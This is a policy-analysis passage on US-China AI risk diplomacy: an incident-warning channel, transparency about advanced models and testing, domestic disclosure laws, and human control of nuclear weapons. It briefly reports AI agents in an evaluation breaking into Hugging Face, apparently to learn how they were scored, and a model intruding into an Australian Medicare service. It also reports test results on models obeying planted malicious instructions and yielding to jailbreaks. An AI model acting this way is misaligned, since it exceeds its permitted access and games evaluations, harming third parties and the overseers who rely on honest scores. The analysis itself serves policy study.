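The Chinese list of September results includes a second promise about crises, after the eight numbered items. Xinhua reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The published sentence does not mention AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, also cites China's foreign ministry for the memorandum and calls the ministry's one-page statement light on details.

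Neither government had announced a signing by early December. The militaries' working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon reported that the two sides had agreed on "the importance of advancing practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). China's defence ministry said they had an in-depth exchange on carrying out what the presidents had agreed (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Neither account mentions the memorandum. The Americans call the working group annual, but it first met in 2020 and, by the Chinese count, this was only its fourth meeting.

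On 15 November the Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the negotiators hoped to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit but that disputes inside the US administration were slowing them down. If the report is right, the US was causing the delay, although China has the worse record of cutting off contact. The summit passed without an announcement.

That same week, from 18 to 20 November, the two militaries met in Shanghai to review how each had carried out an older memorandum, from 2014, on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). This was not progress on the new memorandum, which may have to wait until the US defence secretary visits China. When Global Times reported the ministry's remarks, it mentioned unnamed sources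 who expected that visit soon.

Opinions differ on how strong the military channel now is. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed in November 2025 to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. By July 2026 Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official, was telling an audience at the Chinese embassy that communication was "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). *China-US Agreement Sets Framework but Leaves Key Decisions to November*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, is less positive. It points out that China's Central Military Commission has shrunk to two members, that the new theatre commanders have no history of dialogue with Americans, and that Dong's own position is insecure. Smith's assessment should be discounted somewhat because he was speaking as a guest at an anniversary party for the Chinese army. A new commander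 who has never met his American counterpart, and who has watched his predecessors lose their jobs, is also unlikely to take a sensitive call without asking Beijing first.

### Three cases

In July 2026, two months before the governments agreed on the line, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform on which developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Bessent's wording suggests that Washington would have had to warn Beijing, since this was a serious incident involving an American model, but the New York proposal probably would not have required a warning, because the victim was an American company and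 nobody had attacked China.

Beijing would still have had a reason to want the warning, because many Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with those models. Washington would have given up little by sending it, since METR's findings made the main facts public in August. The line would have been useful for a few days or weeks at most. A threshold that excludes this case would probably exclude most of the incidents on which the two governments could practise.

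If criminals used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack American hospitals, they would run it on their own machines. Its developer could not see the attack or switch the model off, and the Chinese government would have nothing to report. Washington would know first. A line built only for warnings about one's own models would be useless, but a line that also carried questions, as the 1971 agreement allows, could help. American officials could ask whether Chinese police knew of the attackers and whether the developer had any advice on detecting the model's activity. Beijing could say that it was not involved, which would be easier to believe if it also helped to find the culprits.

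This case is the easiest politically because neither government has to admit wrongdoing. It is also where the line would achieve the least, since a warning can't bring back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The line could still keep American officials from treating the use of a Chinese model as proof of a Chinese attack.

The most dangerous case is an AI fault that looks like an attack by the other state. American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue warned in September that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The other government could then have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A company investigation takes days, so the first message would have to go out before anyone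 had established the cause.

The other government might not believe the message either, since an attacker would write "We did not order this" just as an innocent government would. When an American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington explained that it had used faulty target information. The culprit was known and there was a great deal of evidence, but Beijing still rejected the explanation, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for about a week.

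A message about an AI fault is more persuasive if the other side can check part of it. The sender could name the computers the faulty system was operating from, so that the victim could block them, and could shut the system down at a stated time. If the attack then stopped, the victim would have some evidence beyond the sender's word. That would give a cautious leader a reason to wait, though it would not rule out a deliberate strike that had already achieved its aim. Because such a message concerns military forces, it should probably go through the defence ministries, so the unsigned memorandum may matter more here than the AI line. The two governments have not explained how the lines would work together, and in a crisis a trade official and a general could easily send different accounts of the same event.

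### The fear of admitting a failure

Sceptics can object that neither government would use the line when it mattered. Reporting a failure is embarrassing and may expose a weakness that the rival can exploit, and a secretive state is especially unlikely to do it. History gives this objection considerable support. In November 1979 an exercise scenario was mistakenly fed into American warning computers and appeared as a massive Soviet missile attack. The 1971 agreement was in force, but Soviet leaders learned of the false alarm from press reports, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter. In 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until two days after the explosion, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

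The response to Chernobyl supports a narrower version of the objection, because governments committed to reporting only the accidents their neighbours would discover anyway. Within five months they had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed. It requires a country to report an accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger another state. Governments can choose whether to report other accidents, including those with nuclear weapons.

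The AI line can probably work on the same terms. If a fault is already damaging computers in the other country, a government can't hide it by staying silent, and the victim may mistake it for an attack, so the government protects itself by giving a warning. It has no such reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory or the theft of a model, so the line is unlikely to carry news of either.

The worry about exploitation is easier to address if a warning describes an incident's effects but not its causes. The port in the earlier example needs to know which connections to cut, but not why the agent misbehaved. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. The two governments could also agree to keep warnings confidential and not to treat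 them as admissions of guilt. Neither rule would restrain a determined intelligence service, but each would make it easier for an official to send a warning.

Deception is a harder problem, because a government that had planned an attack could use the line to pass it off as an accident. One successful lie on the eve of a war might be worth losing the line. Both sides know this, so they will trust the line least in a crisis, when they most need it. The best remedy is probably a long record of small, truthful messages. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) name this remedy in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, sending passages of literature when there was nothing else to say. American and Chinese officials could start with similar routine tests, then report a few minor incidents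 before a serious one occurs.

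## Minimum transparency about advanced models

A warning about an AI incident comes after something has gone wrong. To judge the danger of a new model earlier, outsiders would need to know what it can do, how its developer tested it and what the tests found. Minimum transparency is the least that developers or governments must disclose for outsiders to make that judgement. The term is analytical and does not appear in any agreement between the United States and China.

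Both countries have many disclosure rules, some of them similar, but these rules require companies to inform customers, regulators or the public at home. Apart from the promised warnings about serious incidents, neither government has committed to telling the other anything about its advanced models.

### Who learns what

"Transparency" can mean disclosure to four audiences. Users may learn that AI made a picture or that they are talking to a chatbot. A company's own government may receive test results and incident reports, often in confidence. The public may be able to read a developer's safety rules and a summary of its tests. A government may also tell its rival what its developers have built.

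Chinese officials can read the safety rules that American companies publish, but the US government learns nothing from confidential files held by China's internet regulator. If documents were the only source of information, China would know more about American models than the United States knows about Chinese ones.

The United States, however, has the advantage in studying the models themselves. Chinese developers release almost all of their models openly, so American testers can download and examine them. The strongest American models are closed, and Chinese officials have no comparable way to study them.

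### What the two governments have promised

In September the two governments considered something more ambitious than they later announced. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed both sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Early warning became the incident channel, but information sharing seems to have been reduced to an exchange of "views", the word used in both governments' lists of results and in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin on the summit.

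Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the issue of transparency. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him comparing AI to "any cross-border activity" and asking for "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". In cross-border banking, supervisors in different countries can ask each other about a troubled lender because they have largely agreed on what counts as capital and what counts as a loss. The United States and China have no such shared definitions for AI models.

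Bessent's November speech is the closest either government has come to a promise about models. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary of the dialogue does not list this subject, according to EconoTimes. In his television interview after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke at length about military AI and chips, but Reuters did not report him mentioning an exchange of testing methods.

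Even if the exchange takes place, "best practices" would cover testing methods but not results. Chinese officials could explain how their laboratories test whether a model can help with biological weapons without revealing how the newest Chinese model scored. The phrase "before their release" also leaves a gap, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it. The OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare statistics service, for example, did so during an internal exercise. Containing models during tests would therefore be a good early subject for the talks, and neither side would have to discuss its products.

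### What can be shared without giving away capability

Definitions are the least risky information to share. If the two governments exchanged written definitions of a loss of control, or of serious help with a biological weapon, they would reveal nothing about their models, and each would find the other's later warnings easier to interpret.

Test procedures are nearly as safe to discuss, because officials can describe them without naming a model. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the experts compare testing protocols, red teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. A protocol might specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, whether its safeguards are switched on and who grades the answers. These details matter because a model that fails to break into a network on one attempt may succeed within fifty.

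Some parts of a test should stay secret, however. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model on them and raise the score without making the model safer, and a detailed question about a pathogen can teach the reader something dangerous. The techniques that good testers use to draw the best performance out of a model also make it more useful in ordinary work, including military work. The two sides could exchange the design of a test and a few harmless sample questions, and keep the rest secret.

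Test results are harder to share. A rival could learn from a high score on a hacking test how good a weapon the model would make, or from a low score that the rival itself is ahead. Reporting only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold would reveal less, but still something. Neither government could safely share a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, an unrepaired software flaw, or a model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

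In the 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union that they were fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks, because they wanted Soviet weapons to be secure too. They did not share the designs, but the idea was still useful to the Soviets. An AI testing method is similar because a competent laboratory can reproduce it from a good description.

Both governments have meanwhile moved to restrict what leaves their countries. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public in response. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. They quote Paul Triolo, who describes Chinese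 access to the latest American models as "politically radioactive".

China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said that they wanted to prevent AI technology from escaping control or spreading improperly, and that normal international exchanges could continue. How much exchange continues will depend largely on how officials interpret "normal". A Chinese engineer who is unsure whether a testing technique is on the list will probably not discuss it with an American.

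### Disclosure rules at home

Because the two governments have promised each other so little, some analysts look for common ground in their domestic laws. The table compares the main Chinese rules with those of California and New York, the two American states with laws on the safety of advanced models. It shows the rules as adopted or agreed by the end of 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after the legislature agreed to amend it. The act takes effect in January 2027.

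| Subject | China | California | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made content | Visible labels and hidden metadata, for text as well as images, audio and video | Large providers must put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and offer users a visible one | None |
| Filing before release | Security assessment and filing for public services that can influence opinion | No filing; developers must publish a report by the time of release | No approval of individual models |
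| Published safety framework | No duty on companies; the state publishes its own guidance | Large developers must publish one | Large developers must publish one |
| Incident reports | Under a general cybersecurity rule, most operators must report serious incidents within four hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No protection specific to AI staff; users may complain to regulators | Protection for certain staff, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the Act |

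China's filing system dates from August 2023, when its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess the service's security and submit the results, with other documents, to the Cyberspace Administration. Officials may test the service themselves. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process (302 by the end of 2024) but not the assessments. The measures do not apply to models used only internally or for research, so the Chinese government gets a good deal of information about consumer products but much less about the most capable unreleased systems.

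A Chinese standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the regulator's guidance. The framework deals more directly with extreme dangers, including loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It matters as evidence of what Chinese officials worry about, but it is guidance and does not oblige any company to publish its test results.

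The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they are used for chat. Before or at release, the developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. China's filing rules contain no equivalent.

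The public sees only part of this information. Companies can black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders have also struggled to tell which companies the law covers. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to fall under it, and OpenAI was the only large one, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

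The reporting deadlines in the table also apply to different events. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare service caused no known injury and would probably not qualify. China's four-hour rule covers serious damage to networks and data from almost any cause, so a faulty AI agent could trigger it even if no one was hurt. Chinese regulators might therefore learn of an agent's intrusion sooner than Californian ones. California's officials may pass the reports they receive to the federal government but do not have to, so the law is not a reliable first step toward warning Beijing.

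At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a 2026 order that sets up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. But most of the American duties in the table come from two states whose approach the president opposes, so a U.S. negotiator could not offer them to China as national commitments.

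### The 2025 comparison of documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic search for common ground, examined 44 policy and company documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and marked 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them then judged separately whether the countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

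They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on "limited user transparency", meaning that people lack important information about the AI they are dealing with. There was less agreement on what to do, with moderate overlap on registration, watermarking, outside audits and model evaluations, and weak overlap on "information disclosure", which covers telling third parties, including the public, about AI systems.

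The two countries' documents agree that users should know something about the AI system they are using. They agree much less on whether developers should give outsiders information about their models, which anyone judging the danger of an advanced model would need.

Documents from both countries called for testing models before and after release, and for standard testing methods. But American documents concentrated on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. The nearest Chinese equivalent, a benchmark from a state-linked research academy, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. Such a test checks whether a chatbot will produce a banned answer, not how much easier the model makes it to build a weapon. Chinese views were also changing during the study. A draft safety standard in 2024 mentioned chemical and biological weapons,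 but a later draft left them out. The framework of September 2025 suggests that the concern has since returned.

Much of the study's American evidence is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and Biden's order, since revoked, supplied a large share of them. The researchers acknowledge this. They also left out state and city rules to compare like with like, so a repeat of the study using the same method would miss SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Chinese sample included 13 company documents, while the American sample included three. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different readers applied the categories, so the grades are informed judgements rather than measurements.

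Their recommendations have nonetheless held up well. They advised the governments to discuss how to test models for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep such models from non-state actors. Bessent described a similar agenda in 2026. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies. They also suggested that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways to trace digital content, bring in Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them.

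### Whether similar rules amount to agreement

Similar domestic rules are arguably a form of agreement, and perhaps the best one available. Like the "parallel" measures that MacCarthy and Schonander favour, they do not require either government to trust the other. Trump opposes global AI regulation, but he could hardly object to China continuing to regulate its own companies. An enforceable law in one country may also protect people in the other better than a vague statement by both presidents.

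Biden's reporting rule required American developers to report their tests to Washington. When Trump revoked it, Beijing lost whatever reassurance the rule had provided, but it had no grounds for complaint because nobody had promised China that the rule would stay. Similar laws can reduce danger while they last, but a government cannot count on a rival's law staying in place unless the rival has committed to keeping it.

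China's rules also have a purpose that Americans do not share. The Interim Measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under the technical standard that companies used for the filing from 2024, a service had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it was supposed to refuse. The tests had to cover risks including incitement to subvert the state. The standard also limited how often a service could refuse questions it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot had to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that Chinese evaluations concentrate more on politically sensitive content than on dangerous capabilities.

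When American and Chinese officials both say they favour testing before release, they may mean different tests. An American agency that received a complete Chinese filing would learn a lot about how the chatbot discusses the Communist Party, but perhaps little about whether the model could attack a power station. Receiving the filing would also help legitimize a censorship system, which is a reasonable ground for American reluctance.

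The Chinese rules could still be useful for safety. A regulator that can make hundreds of companies run a standard set of questions has the staff and legal power to add questions about nerve agents. The United States has no comparable national system. If Beijing decided that biological misuse was as urgent as political dissent, it could probably make its companies test for it faster than Washington could.

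The two countries' rules on labelling are the most alike in practice. China's hidden labels record that AI made the content, which provider made it, and a reference number. California's hidden marks must carry the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. With some technical work, a platform in either country could read both kinds, which would help detect fake videos that spread from one country to the other. The rules still differ in purpose. A Chinese provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request, but it must then keep records of who received the content for at least six months, and the police can use those records to identify satirists as well as fraudsters.

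Similar rules therefore matter most when they concern a technical format and least when they depend on what officials consider harmful. Labels are useful, but they don't show whether an advanced model is dangerous. The Chinese filing and the Californian safety report come closer to addressing that question, but they have much less in common than the labeling rules do.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

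The United States can also get information about some Chinese models without an agreement. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The centre did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company had released the models' weights.

The testers compared DeepSeek's models with several from OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading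 Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

Minimum transparency is meant to provide information like the first two results, which a hospital in either country would want to know before installing the model. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The political measure is different because the American testers marked models down for repeating Beijing's views, while China's filing tests reward acceptable answers on some of the same subjects. A model that did well on one test would tend to do badly on the other. If the two sides ever exchange testing methods, they would be wise to leave political content out.

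The way the US government presented the evaluation made it easier for China to dismiss. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to proclaim American superiority, and his department promotes American AI abroad. Chinese officials already had a reply from earlier disputes, such as in early 2025, when several governments restricted DeepSeek and the foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicizing technology. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither affects whether an agent obeys a planted instruction.

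DeepSeek itself had been more forthcoming. In a Nature paper published two weeks before the American evaluation, its researchers wrote that users could trick its R1 model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that others could weaken the model's safeguards by retraining it. The American testers therefore confirmed and measured a weakness that DeepSeek had already disclosed. A joint announcement of the same facts would have been much harder for either government to use against the other.

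Like Lutnick, Bessent has criticised Chinese models in public. The day after the Shenzhen summit, he said that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, AsiaOne reported. He may be right about the attacks, but he also expects China to compare testing methods with the United States, and Chinese experts will hesitate to discuss a model's weaknesses if they expect American officials to talk about them on television.

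The two governments could begin by testing the same open model, Chinese or American. Each would run its own tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and they would then compare methods and scores in private. This would show whether they mean the same thing by a dangerous model, without revealing secrets about either country's best systems. If their scores differed widely, the experts would have something specific to discuss.

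## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, reached nine weeks before Biden left office, is the clearest on AI between an American and a Chinese president. It is one sentence long and did not require either country to disclose anything.

### The Lima statement

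Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words. Both documents also include a less specific passage on military AI in general. The American text refers to developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner", while the Chinese text uses "a prudent and responsible attitude", a difference that probably comes from translation.

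These are matching statements in separate documents, which makes them firmer than similar domestic rules but weaker than a joint statement or a treaty. They are strong for their kind because the Chinese ministry listed the sentence among the meeting's "common understandings" rather than as Xi's own opinion. But they express only a shared belief that human control is needed. Neither president promised that his country "will" keep a person in control or explained what control requires.

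A Reuters report printed by Dawn described the two countries as agreeing that human beings, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Both governments placed the agreed sentence in a passage about AI, but it does not mention AI, so read literally it also rules out older kinds of automatic launch system.

Sullivan, the national security adviser, told reporters that it was "the first time" the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The position was new for China, since the United States had taken a similar one two years earlier. *Reading between the lines*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the nuclear sentence to be the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's.

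### How Beijing came to accept it

The United States, Britain and France made a more demanding commitment in 2022, before a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. American officials then tried to get China and Russia to promise the same. In November 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would pledge at Woodside not to use AI to control nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge. In May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks on AI, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked Beijing and Moscow to match the Western commitment.

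In September 2024, some 60 governments at a summit on military AI in Seoul endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included the Western wording on human control over nuclear weapons. China did not sign (GZERO Media, 2024), and the White House had already disclosed that Beijing had refused to make such a commitment.

Chinese officials did not explain the refusal in public, but their nuclear policy suggests some reasons. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and wants the United States to promise the same, which Washington will not do. Chinese officials may have seen the American request as a way to look responsible while avoiding that larger question. China also has far fewer warheads than the United States and relies partly on secrecy to protect them. In October 2025 its delegate at the UN opposed uniform standards of nuclear transparency and argued that each state should disclose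 what suits its own forces and circumstances, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Taiwan probably mattered too, since China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

The wording may explain why Xi accepted in November what his officials had refused in September. The Western formula covers everything critical to "informing and executing" a decision, so a government that adopted it could face questions about its radars, computers and launch crews. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so Xi could agree to it without revealing anything about the rest of China's system or signing a text that Western governments had drafted. Biden had no time left to obtain anything broader.

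### From detection to launch

Following a warning through a nuclear command system makes the difference between the two formulas easier to see. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the functions of such a system as awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and carrying out orders. A country that detects what looks like a missile attack goes through six steps.

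| Step | What happens | A possible use of AI | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat or movement | Filter out fires, sunlight and space debris | No |
| Warning | Computers and crews identify a possible launch and raise the alarm | Classify the signal as a missile | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate confidence | No |
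| Decision | The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons, and how | Rank the options | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff send a coded order, and the recipients check that it is genuine | Route the order around damaged links | No |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Retarget or fire the missiles | No |

A machine that fired a nuclear weapon without any order would also break the Lima statement, because no person would have decided to use it. As long as a person makes that decision, either government could automate the other five steps without breaking the statement. The Western formula is much broader. It would also require people to stay involved in assessment, which informs the decision, and in transmission and launch, which execute it.

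The Lima statement does not cover the assessment of attack warnings, so a government could give that job to a machine. One of the best-known escapes from nuclear war happened at this step. In September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. A satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to use nuclear weapons.

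### Four hard cases

If an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and a leader had six minutes to respond, the leader could do little more than decide whether to believe it. The government could still say that it kept to the Lima statement, as long as the leader gave the order to launch in person. RSIS points out that developers have little data for training such a system, so it may do well in simulations and fail in a real alert. An enemy might also have tampered with the training data.

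RSIS also fears that fast AI output will leave less time for thought and diplomacy, but it could give leaders more. If software sorts the signals in one minute instead of four, the leader gains three minutes, as long as the armed forces do not shorten their timetable to match. This time pressure used to concern the United States and Russia more than China, which for decades planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon has since reported that China is building the satellites, radars and missile silos it would need to launch before an enemy's missiles land.

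Human control is harder to judge when an AI ranks the leader's options and the leader always takes the top one. Human planners already prepare the options an American president would choose from, so a prepared list does not by itself remove human control. Constant agreement does not prove that the leader has stopped thinking, since a good adviser may usually be right. But RSIS warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a recommendation that looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. A government could test for this in exercises by feeding the AI false data and watching whether anyone rejects its advice. If nobody ever did, a person would be announcing the decision without really making it. The Lima statement cannot settle the question because neither government defined control.

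A system that launched automatically once the leaders were dead would break the statement on any ordinary reading. The Soviet Union considered building one, but Perimeter, the system it put into service in the 1980s, reportedly still relied on people to launch. Once officials had switched it on, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found them and had lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Automatic launch has had American supporters too. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two defence academics, proposed an AI system with predetermined responses because they feared that faster missiles would leave a president too little time to respond.

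Once the leader is dead, no living person can change the decision to use such a system, so it is hard to see how anyone controls it. A defender could say that the leader made the decision in advance by switching the system on. British prime ministers do something similar when they write sealed letters to submarine commanders, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. But a commander who opens the letter can still doubt that Britain has been destroyed and wait for more evidence, while an automatic system has nobody to do this.

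The Lima statement does not address AI in conventional forces that threaten nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders might use AI to find DF-26 launchers and destroy them to protect ships. The strikes could destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone in Washington intending it. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was disarming them, and might use their remaining nuclear weapons before losing those too. The war would have become nuclear partly because of targets picked by AI, even though humans had made every nuclear decision. Even in peacetime, AI that was good at finding submarines or mobile launchers would give the weaker side a reason to keep its missiles on higher alert.

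### A promise that cost little

Neither government gave anything up in Lima. American policy already required human control, and Xi, who has concentrated authority over the armed forces in himself, is unlikely to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If both leaders already intended to keep that decision, the statement changed neither side's behaviour, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check that a human is in control. Russia's delegate at the UN argued in October 2025 that governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and that declarations made without one can be interpreted in different ways. Russia had its own reasons to resist such declarations, but the case of the AI that ranks options supports the delegate's criticism.

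The statement may be useful even if neither side planned to automate nuclear launch, because intentions can change. Faster missiles and large volumes of sensor data make automation more tempting, and so does the suspicion that a rival already has an automatic launch system. Public denials by both sides can reduce that suspicion, even if they were true all along. The statement also gives officers and officials who oppose automation something to cite within their own governments. Beijing withheld the wording for most of 2024, which it probably would not have done if the wording were worthless.

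The statement has done better as a norm than as a basis for further talks. Within a year, Mexico had used it in a UN resolution to urge other nuclear states to make similar declarations. Sullivan called the agreement an important first step, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024), but the two governments have announced no further step on nuclear command. The statement restrains neither country now, so the case for it is mostly that it would make a later move toward automatic launch more embarrassing.

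### Reaffirmation and UN votes under Trump

Congress wrote a related principle into the annual defence act, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. The act makes it American policy that AI must not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This covers transmission and launch, which the Lima statement omits. But the provision only states policy, and it is weaker than a 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House that would have banned spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. China has published no comparable law.

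Trump's government has reaffirmed human control with its allies Britain and France, but not with China. On 31 October 2025, the day after Trump met Xi in Busan, France delivered an *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the UN on behalf of the three allies. It repeated their 2022 wording on human control and called it a "long-standing commitment".

They were explaining why they had not supported a resolution on that subject, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. Its preamble quotes the Lima statement with approval.

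The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States and China therefore both declined to support a resolution that cited their Lima statement as a good example.

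The three Western governments objected that the resolution gave too little weight to the benefits of AI, which seems too minor a complaint to explain their votes against it. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint but voted in favour, while Japan abstained to keep a balance between risks and opportunities. The resolution's preamble also acknowledges that AI could help to verify disarmament.

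For the United States, dislike of UN rules on AI probably mattered more. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. Its delegation called any UN attempt to decide how AI develops "a gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links both votes to Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI.

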